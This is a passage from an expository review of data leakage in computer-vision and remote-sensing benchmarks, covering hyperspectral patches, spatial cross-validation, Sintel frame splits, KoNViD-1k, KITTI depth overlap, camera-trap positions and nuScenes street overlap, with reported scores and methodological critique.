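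*Information Leakage in Deep Learning-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, a 2023 survey, describes how this practice places near-identical training pixels beside test pixels. Many test pixels also lie inside training patches, so the network processes them during training. The survey cites a finding that more than half of the test pixels enter training this way when 10% of the pixels are used for training and the patches are 3×3. A test pixel stays out of training only if none of its eight neighbours is a training pixel. The probability of that is 0.9⁸, or 43%, which leaves about 57% of test pixels inside training patches.

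The problem is milder than on AICrowd because the labels of these test pixels do not leak. But fields and roofs cover many adjoining pixels, so the training patch's label is usually also correct for the test pixel inside it.

Alkhatib (2026), in *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, compared random and spatially separated training pixels on Pavia University, a standard image with nine types of ground cover. Each of six classifiers trained on 94 pixels per type, with 9×9 patches. Accuracies are in per cent:

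| Classifier | Random pixels | Spatially separated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 3D convolutional network | 96.2 | 55.2 |
| Vision transformer | 91.8 | 51.1 |
| 2D convolutional network | 87.0 | 48.2 |
| MorpMamba | 81.1 | 48.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.5 | 50.2 |
| Support vector machine | 62.2 | 51.3 |

The support vector machine, an older method that relies mainly on the spectrum, moved from last place on the random split to second on the separated one. The networks that make most use of a pixel's surroundings gained far more from the random split than the others. Unlike the duplicates in CIFAR, the random split therefore distorted the ranking as well as the scores. The new order is uncertain, because the separated results had standard deviations of 5 to 9 points between runs and five of the six averages lie within about 3 points of each other.

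Only part of the 41-point drop for the 3D network is inflation. Alkhatib kept the number of training pixels the same but could not preserve their variety, since separated pixels may cover one corner of a meadow and miss how the rest looks.

### Whether spatial validation is too strict

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021), Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues objected to the method that Ploton and colleagues had recommended. A map's average error covers every place on it, and many of those places may be close to a field plot. A test that uses only places far from the plots leaves out those that are easier to predict, so it overstates the map's error.

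They checked this in a simulation that treated an existing forest map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 training points from the map, built a model, and compared its real error over the whole area with each method's estimate, repeating this 500 times. When the training points were spread over the area, random cross-validation estimated the error almost correctly and the spatial methods overestimated it. When the points were clustered, random cross-validation underestimated the error, but the spatial methods overestimated it by a larger margin.

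Wadoux and colleagues recommend a new test sample in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the map's error without a correction for spatial autocorrelation. This holds even if some test points fall next to training points, because they do so only as often as other places on the map.

One reply is that many researchers want to know how well a predictive model performs on independent data, rather than how accurate one map is. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, a 2023 paper, makes this distinction and defends spatial validation for measuring model performance. Kattenborn and colleagues make the same distinction and argue that most remote-sensing studies are about models. Wadoux and colleagues had already argued that nobody has defined what it means to validate a mapping model apart from its map.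 Their objection has some force against Ploton and colleagues, who were assessing a map, but little against a benchmark whose users intend to run the model on cities or forests outside the dataset, since the claim is then about new places.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, propose reconciling the two positions by choosing test parts so that the test points' distances to the training points resemble those of the places on the map. For evenly spread data this is close to a random split, and for clustered data it holds out larger areas. They reran the Amazon simulation with more sampling patterns, and their method gave reliable estimates whenever the training points came from the region to be mapped. Ploton and colleagues' plots lay in dense clusters with large gaps between them, so an R² of 0.53 is probably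 too high for their map as a whole, while 0.14 may be too low for the parts near the plots.

A simpler course is to publish both scores. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) does so and treats them as bounds on the true performance. That is reasonable for a map of the sampled region, but performance elsewhere can fall below the lower bound. When Linnenbrink and colleagues applied their simulated model to a new region, even spatial cross-validation overestimated its performance, because the region contained conditions absent from the training data.

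## MPI Sintel and KoNViD-1k: frames of one video in training and test

In the car-park example, a frame-level split with 80% of frames in training gave a test frame a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having an adjacent frame in the training set. For the first and last frames of a video, which have only one neighbour, the chance is 80%. Counting frames up to two steps away raises the 96% to 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴). With a half-and-half split, the chance is 75% for adjacent frames and 94% for frames up to two steps away. Developers often thin a video before splitting it. Keeping every tenth frame, for example, leaves these probabilities unchanged but makes the nearest training frame ten times as distant in time. Frames that far apart may look different if the camera is in a moving car, but they can remain near-duplicates if the camera is fixed or an ultrasound probe is held still.

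### The UCF101 group rule

In action recognition, the task of naming what people in a video are doing, dataset builders had a rule against such splits by 2012. For *UCF101*, Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) collected 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions, such as archery and knitting, with an average length of seven seconds. They sorted the clips for each action into 25 groups of four to seven that share features such as the background or the actors. On the dataset's web page, *UCF101*, the Center for Research in Computer Vision tells users to keep each group on one side of the split, because the clips in a group come from a single long video and sharing them between training and test "would give high performance".

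Without this rule, a random split of whole clips would leak about as much as a random split of frames. Each test clip shares its group with three to six other clips. With 80% of clips in training, the chance that at least one of those others is in the training set is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³) for the smallest groups and higher for larger ones.

Soomro and colleagues tested a simple classifier by holding out one group of each action at a time, and it labelled 44.5% of the clips correctly. The web page now asks for three fixed splits, on which the classifier scored 43.9%. *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016) notes that these splits also keep groups whole. Soomro and colleagues did not publish a score for a random split, so their results do not show how much keeping groups whole matters.

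### Surface colour and shading in MPI Sintel

MPI Sintel, a dataset made from an open-source animated film, allows such a comparison. Researchers use it for intrinsic image decomposition, which separates the colour of surfaces from the light that falls on them. Each pixel value I is roughly the product of the surface colour R and the shading S:

I = R × S.

A pixel with the value 0.4 could show a pale wall in shade (0.8 × 0.5) or a darker wall in full light (0.4 × 1). A single photograph isn't enough to tell which, but the software that rendered Sintel can output the exact surface colours, which gives researchers a correct answer to test against. A network that was trained on frames showing the same wall can reproduce the memorised colour without separating it from the lighting.

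Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured how much the choice of split changes the score. The measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the true pixels. Higher scores are better. A gain of 3 dB halves the squared error, and a gain of 10 dB divides it by ten.

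Woo trained UNet, a common network for tasks that turn one image into another, three times on each of three splits. The last column converts the average PSNR into a typical error per pixel, the square root of the MSE:

| Test frames | PSNR for surface colour | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 17.65 dB | 0.131 |
| Later frames of the training scenes | 17.28 dB | 0.137 |
| New scenes | 16.16 dB | 0.156 |

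The 1.49 dB gap between random frames and new scenes means the squared error was about 41% higher on new scenes. In a separate comparison, Woo trained three networks on data split by random frames and by whole scenes, with 30 passes through the training data. The frame-level split raised the score by 1.88 dB for a plain five-layer network, 1.97 dB for UNet and 1.60 dB for a network of Woo's own design.

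Testing on later frames of the same scenes removed only a quarter of the 1.49 dB gap. Woo attributes the rest to characters, materials and lighting that persist through a scene, which would make correlated scenes a bigger problem than adjacent frames. The experiment cannot fully separate the two because the scenes are short, most of them 50 frames according to *DARN* (2016), an earlier paper on the same task. If the last fifth of a 50-frame scene is the test set, no test frame is more than ten frames from a training frame, less than half a second of film. The 0.37 dB between the first two rows is also within the noise, since UNet scored 18.07 dB on random frames in the three-network comparison and 17.65 dB here.

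### Weaknesses in the Sintel comparison

Woo reports that the gap is statistically significant at the 1% level for all three networks, based on a paired t-test, which compares the average difference between matched runs with how much that difference varies. But each network had only three runs, and the published t values do not support such small p-values with three pairs. For UNet, t = 5.18 gives p ≈ 0.035, compared with the reported 0.0004. For Woo's own network, t = 2.81 gives p ≈ 0.11, compared with 0.009.

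The main problem is that the test set for new scenes contains only about five scenes, which more runs would not fix. Its 200 or so frames are closer to five independent observations than to 200. The shading scores depend heavily on which scenes are in the test set. They varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 dB, nearly as much as the gap itself. The agreement between the three networks also adds less support than it seems to, since an unusually hard set of scenes would probably lower all three scores. Woo recommends cross-validation by scene, so that every scene is used for testing once.

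The two splits also differ in more than leakage. Their test images are different, since the random split takes them from all 23 scenes and the split by scene takes them from five. The network tested on new scenes was also trained on 18 scenes instead of 23. A cleaner experiment would use the same test frames from five scenes for two networks, one trained with other frames from those scenes and the other with the same number of frames from scenes outside the test set.

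Even so, the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, because other researchers had seen it long before. *Direct Intrinsics* (2015) had already reported results on both kinds of split, although Woo presents the measurement as the first of its kind. The lowest squared error in *Direct Intrinsics*, averaged over colour and shading, was 0.0096 on random frames and 0.0215 on new scenes, a difference of 3.5 dB. *Revisiting Deep Intrinsic Image Decompositions* (2017) also used both splits and described the split by scene as harder.

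Researchers kept splitting datasets by random frame partly because they wanted to compare their results with older ones. The developers of DARN used the frame-level split for this reason but advised others against it. *Constrained Structured Regression with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) did not train on the frame-level split, because its training and test images overlap so much.

The gap may grow much wider with longer training. Earlier versions of Woo's network reached nearly 29 dB on random frames, while the final version scored 15.98 dB on new scenes after its full training. Woo calls this 13 dB gap an observation because it did not come from a controlled experiment. Memorisation is still a plausible explanation, since longer training did not improve the score on new scenes, which was already 16.08 dB after 30 passes.

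### KoNViD-1k: test videos in an earlier stage of training

A split can keep each video's frames together and still leak if the model learned from the test videos at an earlier stage. This happened with KoNViD-1k, a set of 1,200 videos, each with the average quality rating viewers gave it, from 1 to 5. Models have to predict this rating from the video alone, and researchers score them by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the videos in the same order as the viewers and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Two methods published in 2019, CNN-SVR and CNN-LSTM, reportedly reached 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best earlier method. Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe (2022) rebuilt both methods in *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* and could not get near 0.85 without introducing leakage.

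Both methods have two stages. In the first, a network pretrained to recognise objects learns to sort single frames into five quality classes, with each frame's class based on its video's rating. In the second, this network computes an embedding of each frame, and another model learns to predict the video's rating from the embeddings. CNN-SVR pools a video's embeddings into one vector, while CNN-LSTM processes them in order.

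According to the original papers, the first stage used 960 videos and left out the other 240 for testing. However, the final scores seem to have come from cross-validation over all 1,200 videos. If so, about 80% of the test videos in each round had already been used in the first stage, where the network learned from their ratings. The second stage treats each video as one item, and no video was in both its training set and its test set. Comparing the two lists would therefore not have revealed the leak, which was in the embeddings.

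The developer made a second error in the first stage by pooling frames from the 960 videos and then dividing them at random into training and validation sets, so nearly every video had frames in both. The original papers reported a validation accuracy of more than 95%. When Götz-Hahn and colleagues kept all frames of each video in the same set, the network classified only 46.5% of test frames correctly, slightly more than the 41.1% it would have got by always choosing the most common class. Validation frames are meant to show when a network has begun to memorise its training data, but these came from the same videos as the training frames, so training continued well past that point.

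The team then tested each error separately and both together:

| Test videos used in the first stage | Validation frames in the first stage | CNN-SVR | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% | From the training videos | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| About 80% | From other videos | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| None | From the training videos | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| None | From other videos | 0.67 | 0.63 |

With both errors corrected, the two methods score well below the older method's 0.78. They also do little better than versions that skip the first stage, which scored 0.66 and 0.60.

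For CNN-SVR, early access to the test videos adds 0.02 on its own and faulty validation adds 0.06, but together they add 0.18. A likely reason is that early access helps only if the network trains long enough to memorise the test videos, and proper validation stops training before then. The 0.06 is harder to explain, since faulty validation should not help on videos the network has never seen. Götz-Hahn and colleagues do not explain it, and with only five random splits, some of the difference may be chance.

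This is stronger evidence than the drop on Sintel, because the team reproduced the published scores by putting the errors back. The test videos were always drawn at random from the same 1,200, so a harder test set cannot explain the difference. The frame-pooling error is especially well supported, because an early version of the developer's public code contains it. The evidence for the reuse of test videos is the papers' description of the cross-validation and the close match in scores.

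Götz-Hahn and colleagues found related errors in methods that rate still images. DeepBIQ had a published rank correlation of 0.96 on TID2013, a set of artificially degraded photographs. A rebuilt version scored 0.96 when its first stage used the whole dataset and 0.64 when it did not. MultiGAP-NRIQA scored 0.97 on KADID-10k, which contains 81 photographs in 125 degraded versions each. A random split puts versions of nearly every photograph in both the training and test sets, much like frames of one video. Keeping all versions of each photograph in the same set lowered the score to 0.81.

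The approach did not explain the result for another method, DeepRN, from a paper Saupe had co-authored. The paper's lead author acknowledged that DeepRN's first stage had used the entire dataset, but reintroducing that error did not reproduce the published score of 0.92, and the team could not find out what else had gone wrong.

### KITTI: depth networks trained on detection images

A leak can also come from a component trained for another benchmark. Several benchmarks use the same KITTI driving recordings from Karlsruhe, Germany. One tests how well a network estimates the distance to each pixel, and another tests how well it places 3D boxes around cars. Some single-camera detectors, known as pseudo-LiDAR detectors, rely on a depth network from the first benchmark. They convert its distance estimates into a cloud of 3D points, like the output of a laser scanner, and a second network detects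 cars in the cloud.

Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020), in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, compared the image lists of the two benchmarks. Of the 3,769 images in the usual validation set for detection, 1,226 (32.5%) were also in the usual training set for depth. The detectors' depth networks had trained on these images, with the true distances as labels, though the detectors themselves had not. Distance is the hardest part of the task, so this gave the detectors a considerable advantage.

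To remove the overlap, the researchers trained a new depth network on 22,287 images, all taken at least 200 m from any image in the detection training and validation sets. They then retested two detectors. The scores are average precision for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Detector | Depth training images | Validation score | Official test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pseudo-LiDAR | Usual set | 13.40 | 6.40 |
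| Original pseudo-LiDAR | At least 200 m away | 9.35 | 6.86 |
| PatchNet | Usual set | 18.22 | 8.70 |
| PatchNet | At least 200 m away | 10.55 | 7.42 |

The official test set can serve as a control because neither depth network trained on the recordings it comes from, which KITTI has not released. With the new depth network, the two detectors' validation scores fell by 4.1 and 7.7 points, but their test scores changed by only +0.5 and −1.3. If the changes in test score reflect the new network's general quality, the overlap had added about 4.5 points to one detector's validation score and 6.4 to the other's, roughly a third of each original score.

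Simonelli and colleagues are more pessimistic about the separation. Even after it, validation scores were up to 10 points above test scores, compared with 3 to 5 points for detectors that work directly from the image. They suspect that the sets are still dependent because their streets look similar, and they advise against using the validation set for comparisons. But the 10-point gap is for the easiest cars. In the moderate category, the official benchmark's reference, the remaining gaps are 2.5 and 3.1 points, no more than they consider typical of the other detectors.

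In *An Empirical Study of Pseudo-Labeling for Image-based 3D Object Detection*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2022) measured how much a detector gains from training on frames recorded near its validation images. They used a laser-based model to label extra KITTI frames automatically, then trained a camera-based detector on 14,940 of them. The detector scored 23.49 when they excluded frames from places close to the validation images, and 38.56 when they did not. The validation images and the number of training frames were the same in both cases.

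Training set size matters little here, because training on all 23,488 frames, including nearby ones, raised the score only to 40.05. Some of the 15-point gap may reflect a loss of variety, since the exclusion removed whole stretches of road. The gap was also measured on a detector that itself trained on the nearby frames, which is a more direct leak than one through a depth network.

The leak spread because researchers reused depth networks and their depth maps. The survey *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022) finds that it affects almost all single-camera detectors that use ready-made depth maps. Two papers offered cleaner training sets for depth. *OCM3D* (2021) excluded every scene in the detection validation set and retrained earlier detectors on that basis. *Is Pseudo-Lidar needed for Monocular 3D Object detection?* (2021) removed all images taken within 50 m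 of a detection image.

### Floating debris filmed from a riverbank

Frame-level leakage also affects small field projects, where a team may have only a few hours of footage. For *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues filmed a small river near Strasbourg with two cameras on the bank. On one day in March 2025, they released bottles, plastic bags, polystyrene and wood upstream of the cameras and paddled kayaks past. This produced 6,013 images with labelled boxes around human-made debris, natural debris and boats.

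They trained two detectors from YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, on two splits of the data. For the first, they split the images at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and test. For the second, they clustered images of the same scene into 53 groups before splitting in the same proportions. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted a detection if the shared area of the predicted and labelled boxes was at least half of their combined area. The score fell from 0.939 on the random split to 0.488 on the clustered split for the smaller detector, and from 0.962 to 0.536 for the larger one.

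These drops measure inflation only indirectly, because the two test sets contain different images and the grouped one probably covers only about five scenes. The grouped training set also has 424 examples of natural debris instead of 601, which may partly explain why the smaller detector found only 29% of such objects, down from 82%.

The results for human-made debris are easier to interpret. The grouped version has slightly more training examples of it (8,978 against 8,635), but the share that the smaller detector found fell from 97% to 63%. A shortage of examples cannot explain that drop, although harder test scenes could. Both detectors found all the boats on either split, possibly because kayaks are large and distinctive, or because the same few kayaks passed the cameras repeatedly and so appeared in several groups.

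Some of the low score on the grouped split came from a gap in the training data. Grimmer and colleagues added images of the empty river from two days in February, until these made up 20% of the dataset. The scores rose to 0.618 and 0.648, as the detectors mistook fewer reflections and eddies for debris.

Even the grouped scores apply only to new scenes at the same two camera positions, with objects the team released on a single dry day. Performance could be lower on another river, or on the broken and weathered debris that heavy rain washes downstream.

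## Caltech Camera Traps: the same camera position in training and test

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one place, often for months, to take pictures when it detects heat or movement. The animals, weather and time of day change, but the background barely does. Camera traps provide a cleaner test of correlated scenes than the short scenes of MPI Sintel, because researchers can leave a day or more between training and test images and still test on the same background.

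Each position also has its own mix of species, so the background can help predict the label. Suppose 90% of the animals at camera A are coyotes and 10% are bobcats, and the proportions at camera B are the reverse. A model that recognises only the two backgrounds and predicts the more common species for each will be right for 90% of new images from these cameras. At new positions where the two species are equally common overall, it will be right about half the time, because it has learned nothing about either animal.

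### Odd days and new positions

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much a classifier's accuracy drops at camera positions it wasn't trained on. They chose 20 positions at random from the Caltech Camera Traps collection, with 57,868 images from the American Southwest and 15 classes of animal. Because all the cameras were in one region, the species and vegetation were broadly the same across positions.

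They reserved nine random positions for testing and one for validation. At the other ten, they used images from even days for training, apart from a share for validation, and images from odd days for testing. This produced 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from the training positions and 23,275 from new positions. The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network that had already learned from ImageNet. Its error rates, in per cent, were:

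| Images | Odd days at the training positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, including empty ones | 20.83 | 41.08 |
| Whole images with animals | 19.06 | 41.04 |
| Cropped animals | 8.14 | 19.56 |

Near-duplicates cannot explain these gaps. The cameras take bursts of up to five pictures, about a second apart, and splitting by day keeps each burst on one side of the split. Empty images from the same camera at the same time on successive days can also look almost identical, but when Beery and colleagues removed the empty images and retrained, the gap grew from 20 points to 22.

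As on Sintel, part of the gap may come from harder test scenes. The nine test positions were chosen at random, which makes a large difference in difficulty less likely, but nine is a small sample.

Beery and colleagues also considered whether a different mix of species could be responsible, but thought this unlikely because the overall mix was similar in the two test sets. That argues against the new positions having more of the difficult species, but it does not rule out the shortcut in the coyote example, where the overall mix is also the same. That shortcut depends on the mix at each position, which differed a great deal from one position to another.

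Training on more images from the same camera positions improved accuracy at new positions only slightly. When the researchers used all the available images per training position instead of a quarter of them, accuracy on cropped animals rose from 80.6% to 83.4%. They also estimated that a species needs 10,000 training images to reach the same error rate at new positions as it does with 500 at familiar ones. That twentyfold difference is a rough estimate because it comes from lines that fit the data poorly (an average R² of 0.26).

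Performance dropped much less at new camera positions for locating animals than for naming them. A detector's average precision was about 77 at the training positions and 71 at new ones. When the most confident detection in each burst decided the result, average precision was about 85 at both. This fits the idea that classifiers rely on which species are common at each position, since knowing this helps to name an animal but not to find it.

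### What cropping shows about the background

Cropping to the animal removes most of the background, and it roughly halved the gap, from 22.0 to 11.4 points. The background may not explain the whole reduction, because cropping also enlarges the animal. Inception-v3 received images 299 pixels wide, so an animal spanning a tenth of the picture was about 30 pixels across, while a cropped one filled most of the input.

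This enlargement matters, because cropping reduced the error at the training positions from 19.06% to 8.14%. If cropping had only removed a useful clue, that error should have risen. Cropping eliminated 57% of the errors at the training positions and 52% at the new ones. If the larger view of the animal corrected about half of all mistakes at both, the pattern would be much the same even if the classifier had never used the background. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gap between training and new positions comes from the background and how much from animal size.

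Later work makes a stronger case for the background. Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, trained newer networks on the same Caltech images in three forms: whole, cropped to the animal, and cropped with the remaining background blanked out. They found the animals with MegaDetector, a detector built for camera traps, and outlined them with Segment Anything, a general tool for separating objects from their surroundings. Averaged over three networks, the accuracies were:

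| Input | Training positions | New position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 points |
| Cropped | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 points |
| Cropped, background removed | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 points |

Here cropping removed 28% of the errors at the training positions and 45% at the new one. Enlargement alone could explain that difference only if it helped much more at an unfamiliar position, so the background probably contributed to the networks' errors there. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its classifiers did better on crops than on whole camera-trap frames, even when the frames were 896 pixels wide instead of 224. The higher resolution gave two of the three networks only modest gains.

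Blanking out the background left inside the crop did not shrink the remaining gap (last row of the table), which suggests that this background does not explain it. However, the blanking was imperfect because Segment Anything often failed on small animals in infrared pictures. A crop also keeps other traces of the camera position, including the type of flash, the camera's angle and its usual distance from the animals. The same individual animals may also return to a camera. In one burst from a new position, the 2018 classifier labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, which is a failure to recognise the animal rather than an effect of the scenery.

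For their 2024 comparison, Vyskočil and Picek used the validation images. Although 1,725 of these come from outside the training positions, they were all taken at a single camera position, so the gap could be quite different at another. The researchers attribute MegaDetector's smaller benefit on their European dataset to that dataset's probable absence from its training data, which suggests that MegaDetector may have been trained on the Caltech images.

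Their results suggest, with the same caution, that testing at camera positions used in training can distort the ranking of models. Of nine networks tested on whole images, ResNeXt-50 was the most accurate at the training positions (86.8%) and the least accurate at the new one (35.8%). EfficientViT-L3 was second from last at the training positions (83.5%) and first at the new one (60.4%).

### iWildCam's split by position

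*The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) explains that iWildCam, an annual contest in analysing camera-trap images, separated training and test images by location in all four contests from 2018 to 2021 to stop models from fitting one set of backgrounds. In the 2021 data, some locations had several cameras with different backgrounds. Splitting by location keeps those cameras together, whereas splitting by camera could put neighbouring views of one site in both the training and test sets.

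The contests varied in how different the test images were from the training images. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) used 143 locations in the American Southwest, so the main change was the background. In *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019), competitors trained on the Caltech images and tested on images from Idaho. A simple classifier reached only 27.6% accuracy, but the region and the mix of species had changed along with the cameras, so the low score does not measure background memorisation. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) covered 12 countries, with 441 training locations and 111 test locations.

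*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models under changed conditions, adapted the 2020 contest data to include both kinds of test. It used macro F1, which scores each species on both missed animals and false identifications, then averages the scores with equal weight. A standard network scored 47.0 on images taken by the training cameras on other dates and 31.0 on images from new cameras. The gap was still large with hundreds of training positions, although Beery and colleagues had expected it to narrow with many more than ten.

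The first version of this benchmark also had near-duplicates across the split, because it randomly assigned images from the training cameras to training or test, which could separate pictures from the same burst. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares many networks on that version and on the later one, which splits the images by date. On the first version, networks pretrained on ImageNet all scored high on the familiar cameras, but their scores on new cameras varied widely, so the familiar-camera score was almost useless for choosing a network for new places. On the later version, the two scores rose together much more closely. The training settings differed slightly between the two comparisons, but the change in the split is probably the main cause. Some near-identical empty frames remain even in the later version.

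### Testing the same cameras on later dates

Many conservation projects keep their cameras in place for years, so the right test for them uses camera positions already seen in training. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) keeps the same cameras in training and test for this reason. Each trigger produced a pair of similar images, so the split kept each pair together to avoid near-duplicates across training and test.

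But the scene at a familiar camera position also changes with the seasons. In the 2018 experiment, Beery and colleagues alternated days between training and test because the vegetation and the species present changed over time, which made the test harder when they split the data at a single date. Alternating was a sensible way to isolate the effect of position, but the 19.06% error was therefore measured on days in between the training days. It is probably too low for a model that will run on next season's pictures.

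Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested models on later images from the same cameras used in training. They assembled records from 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 images over at least six months, and divided each record into periods of about 30 days or more. They trained a model on all the periods up to a given point, tested it on the next one, and repeated this through the record. Their accuracy measure gives every species equal weight.

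Their starting point was BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images of living things that can name species without any training pictures from the camera in question. It exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. On 20 cameras chosen to span this range, further training had very different effects depending on how the researchers did it:

| Model | Average accuracy |
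|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary training on all earlier periods | 53.2% |
| Adjusted training on all earlier periods | 82.2% |
| Adjusted training on all periods, including later ones | 90.4% |

The adjusted training changes only a small set of added weights and corrects for the imbalance between common and rare species. On average, the two most common species at a camera make up about 71% of its images, so ordinary training teaches the model to favour them, even though the mix of species can change completely by the next period.

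The last two rows suggest how much a random split of one camera's archive could inflate a score. Such a split would also draw training and test images from the same months, so it might give a score close to 90.4% when the model available at the time would have scored 82.2%. Not all of the 8.2-point difference would be inflation, because the model in the last row also had more training data. Near-duplicates should contribute little to the difference, because Jeon and colleagues kept bursts together when dividing each period into training and test images.

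Training on images from a camera position does not always raise the score there. With ordinary training on all periods, the model was less accurate than the original BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras, and the adjusted method reduced this to 72. The equal weighting of species may partly explain the lower accuracy. Guessing a position's usual animal raises the score when common species dominate the test, as they did in the 2018 experiment, but helps little when rare species count just as much.

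A camera may also need a long record before training on it helps. At eight cameras with more than a year of data, a model trained on only the first quarter of the periods scored 73.1% on the rest, below the 76.2% that BioCLIP 2 scored without further training. A model trained on the first three-quarters scored 82.7%, although it was tested on fewer and different months.

These accuracies depend on the user already knowing which species live near the camera. When Jeon and colleagues made BioCLIP 2 choose among all 1,096 classes in the study instead of the camera's own list, its average accuracy at ten cameras fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. With adjusted training on earlier periods, the same change lowered accuracy only from 83.7% to 76.7%, probably because the model had learned which animals appear at each camera.

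## nuScenes: the same streets in training and test

An online mapping network draws the road around a car from what the car's sensors record at one moment, usually six or seven cameras and sometimes a laser scanner. The network must therefore predict the street layout itself, whereas the place in a camera-trap picture is only the background to the animal. The map covers an area 60 m long and 30 m wide and shows lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. Self-driving cars can instead use a detailed map made in advance, but such maps are expensive to make and keep up to date. Online mapping is for streets without one, so its test score should measure performance on new streets.

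The network outputs each element as a series of points. To compare a predicted line P with a true line Q, researchers use the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other line, in both directions:

d(P, Q) = ½ [mean over p in P of min |p − q| + mean over q in Q of min |q − p|].

A prediction counts as correct if this distance is below a threshold of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m. A predicted divider that runs parallel to the true one but 70 cm to the side is therefore wrong at the 0.5 m threshold and correct at the other two. Researchers compute the average precision for each of the three kinds of element at each threshold. This score is higher when a model finds more of the true lines and adds fewer false ones. The mAP is the mean of the nine scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

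Most mapping researchers train and test on nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, or Argoverse 2, recorded in six US cities. Each dataset has 1,000 short drives, with each drive placed entirely in training, validation or test. The datasets were designed for other tasks, such as detecting vehicles and predicting their movements. Splitting by drive is reasonable for detecting cars, since a second drive past the same junction a week later will record different ones. But the lane markings will be the same, so a split for mapping should keep all the data from a street together.

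Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *StreamMapNet*, warned that a model could memorise which map belongs to which location and still fail completely on a new street. They counted all the area within 30 m of the car and found that 85% of the nuScenes validation area and 54% of the Argoverse 2 validation area was also in the training set. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, counted images taken within 5 m of a training image. These made up 79.4% of the validation set and 85.5% of the test set on nuScenes, and 45.0% and 41.9% on Argoverse 2.

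### The near and far splits

Lilja and colleagues built two kinds of split that use different streets for training, validation and test. For the near split, they drew boundaries by hand within each city and assigned 70% of the images to training and 15% each to validation and test. They balanced the types of district and, on nuScenes, checked that weather and time of day were balanced too. Some nuScenes drives cross a boundary, so about 1% of the validation and test images are still within 5 m of a training image, but this hardly affects the results. When Lilja and colleagues left out every validation and test image within 60 m of a training image, the scores of MapTRv2, a widely used mapping network, changed by at most 0.4 points.

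The far split holds out whole cities or districts for testing and rotates which ones are held out. On Argoverse 2, the model is tested in cities it was not trained on. On nuScenes, Boston supplies more than half of the images and is always in the training set, along with part of Singapore. The test images come from other districts of Singapore, so the model is never tested in a new city.

Lilja and colleagues trained existing methods on the original and near splits. The test scores, in mAP, were:

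| Method | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, near | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 54.8 | 18.2 | 42.0 | 32.9 |
| MapTR | 59.9 | 19.7 | 62.1 | 48.2 |
| MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 65.3 | 55.2 |
| StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 60.8 | 52.6 |

On the far split, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. Methods that label grid cells instead of drawing lines also did worse on the near split.

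These drops alone do not prove memorisation, since the near split has different test streets. A more direct sign is that MapTR drew road features hidden from the cameras. After training on the original split, it correctly drew a branch leading to a parallel road that was not visible in any of the images, and a lane divider on the far side of a row of trucks and barriers. After training on the near split, it drew neither. MapTR uses only the current images, so it could not have got these features from earlier frames of the drive.

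Lilja and colleagues picked such examples by eye and did not count them. They also acknowledge that, in an Argoverse 2 image, a model might infer a hidden line from the width of the road or the annotators' habits. That explanation is less convincing for an entire side branch.

As on AICrowd, label errors give memorisation a further advantage. In nuScenes, every drive past a given place shares the same map, so a model can learn the map's errors in training and repeat them in the test. *CAMAv2* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of mapped lane lines that do not exist on the road and visible lines that the map lacks. A model that draws only what the cameras show loses points on both. In one of Lilja and colleagues' examples, the network trained on the near split drew dividers that were plainly visible but missing from the map. Scores on new streets may therefore be somewhat too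 low, although neither group measured by how much.

### Four times as many frames of the same streets

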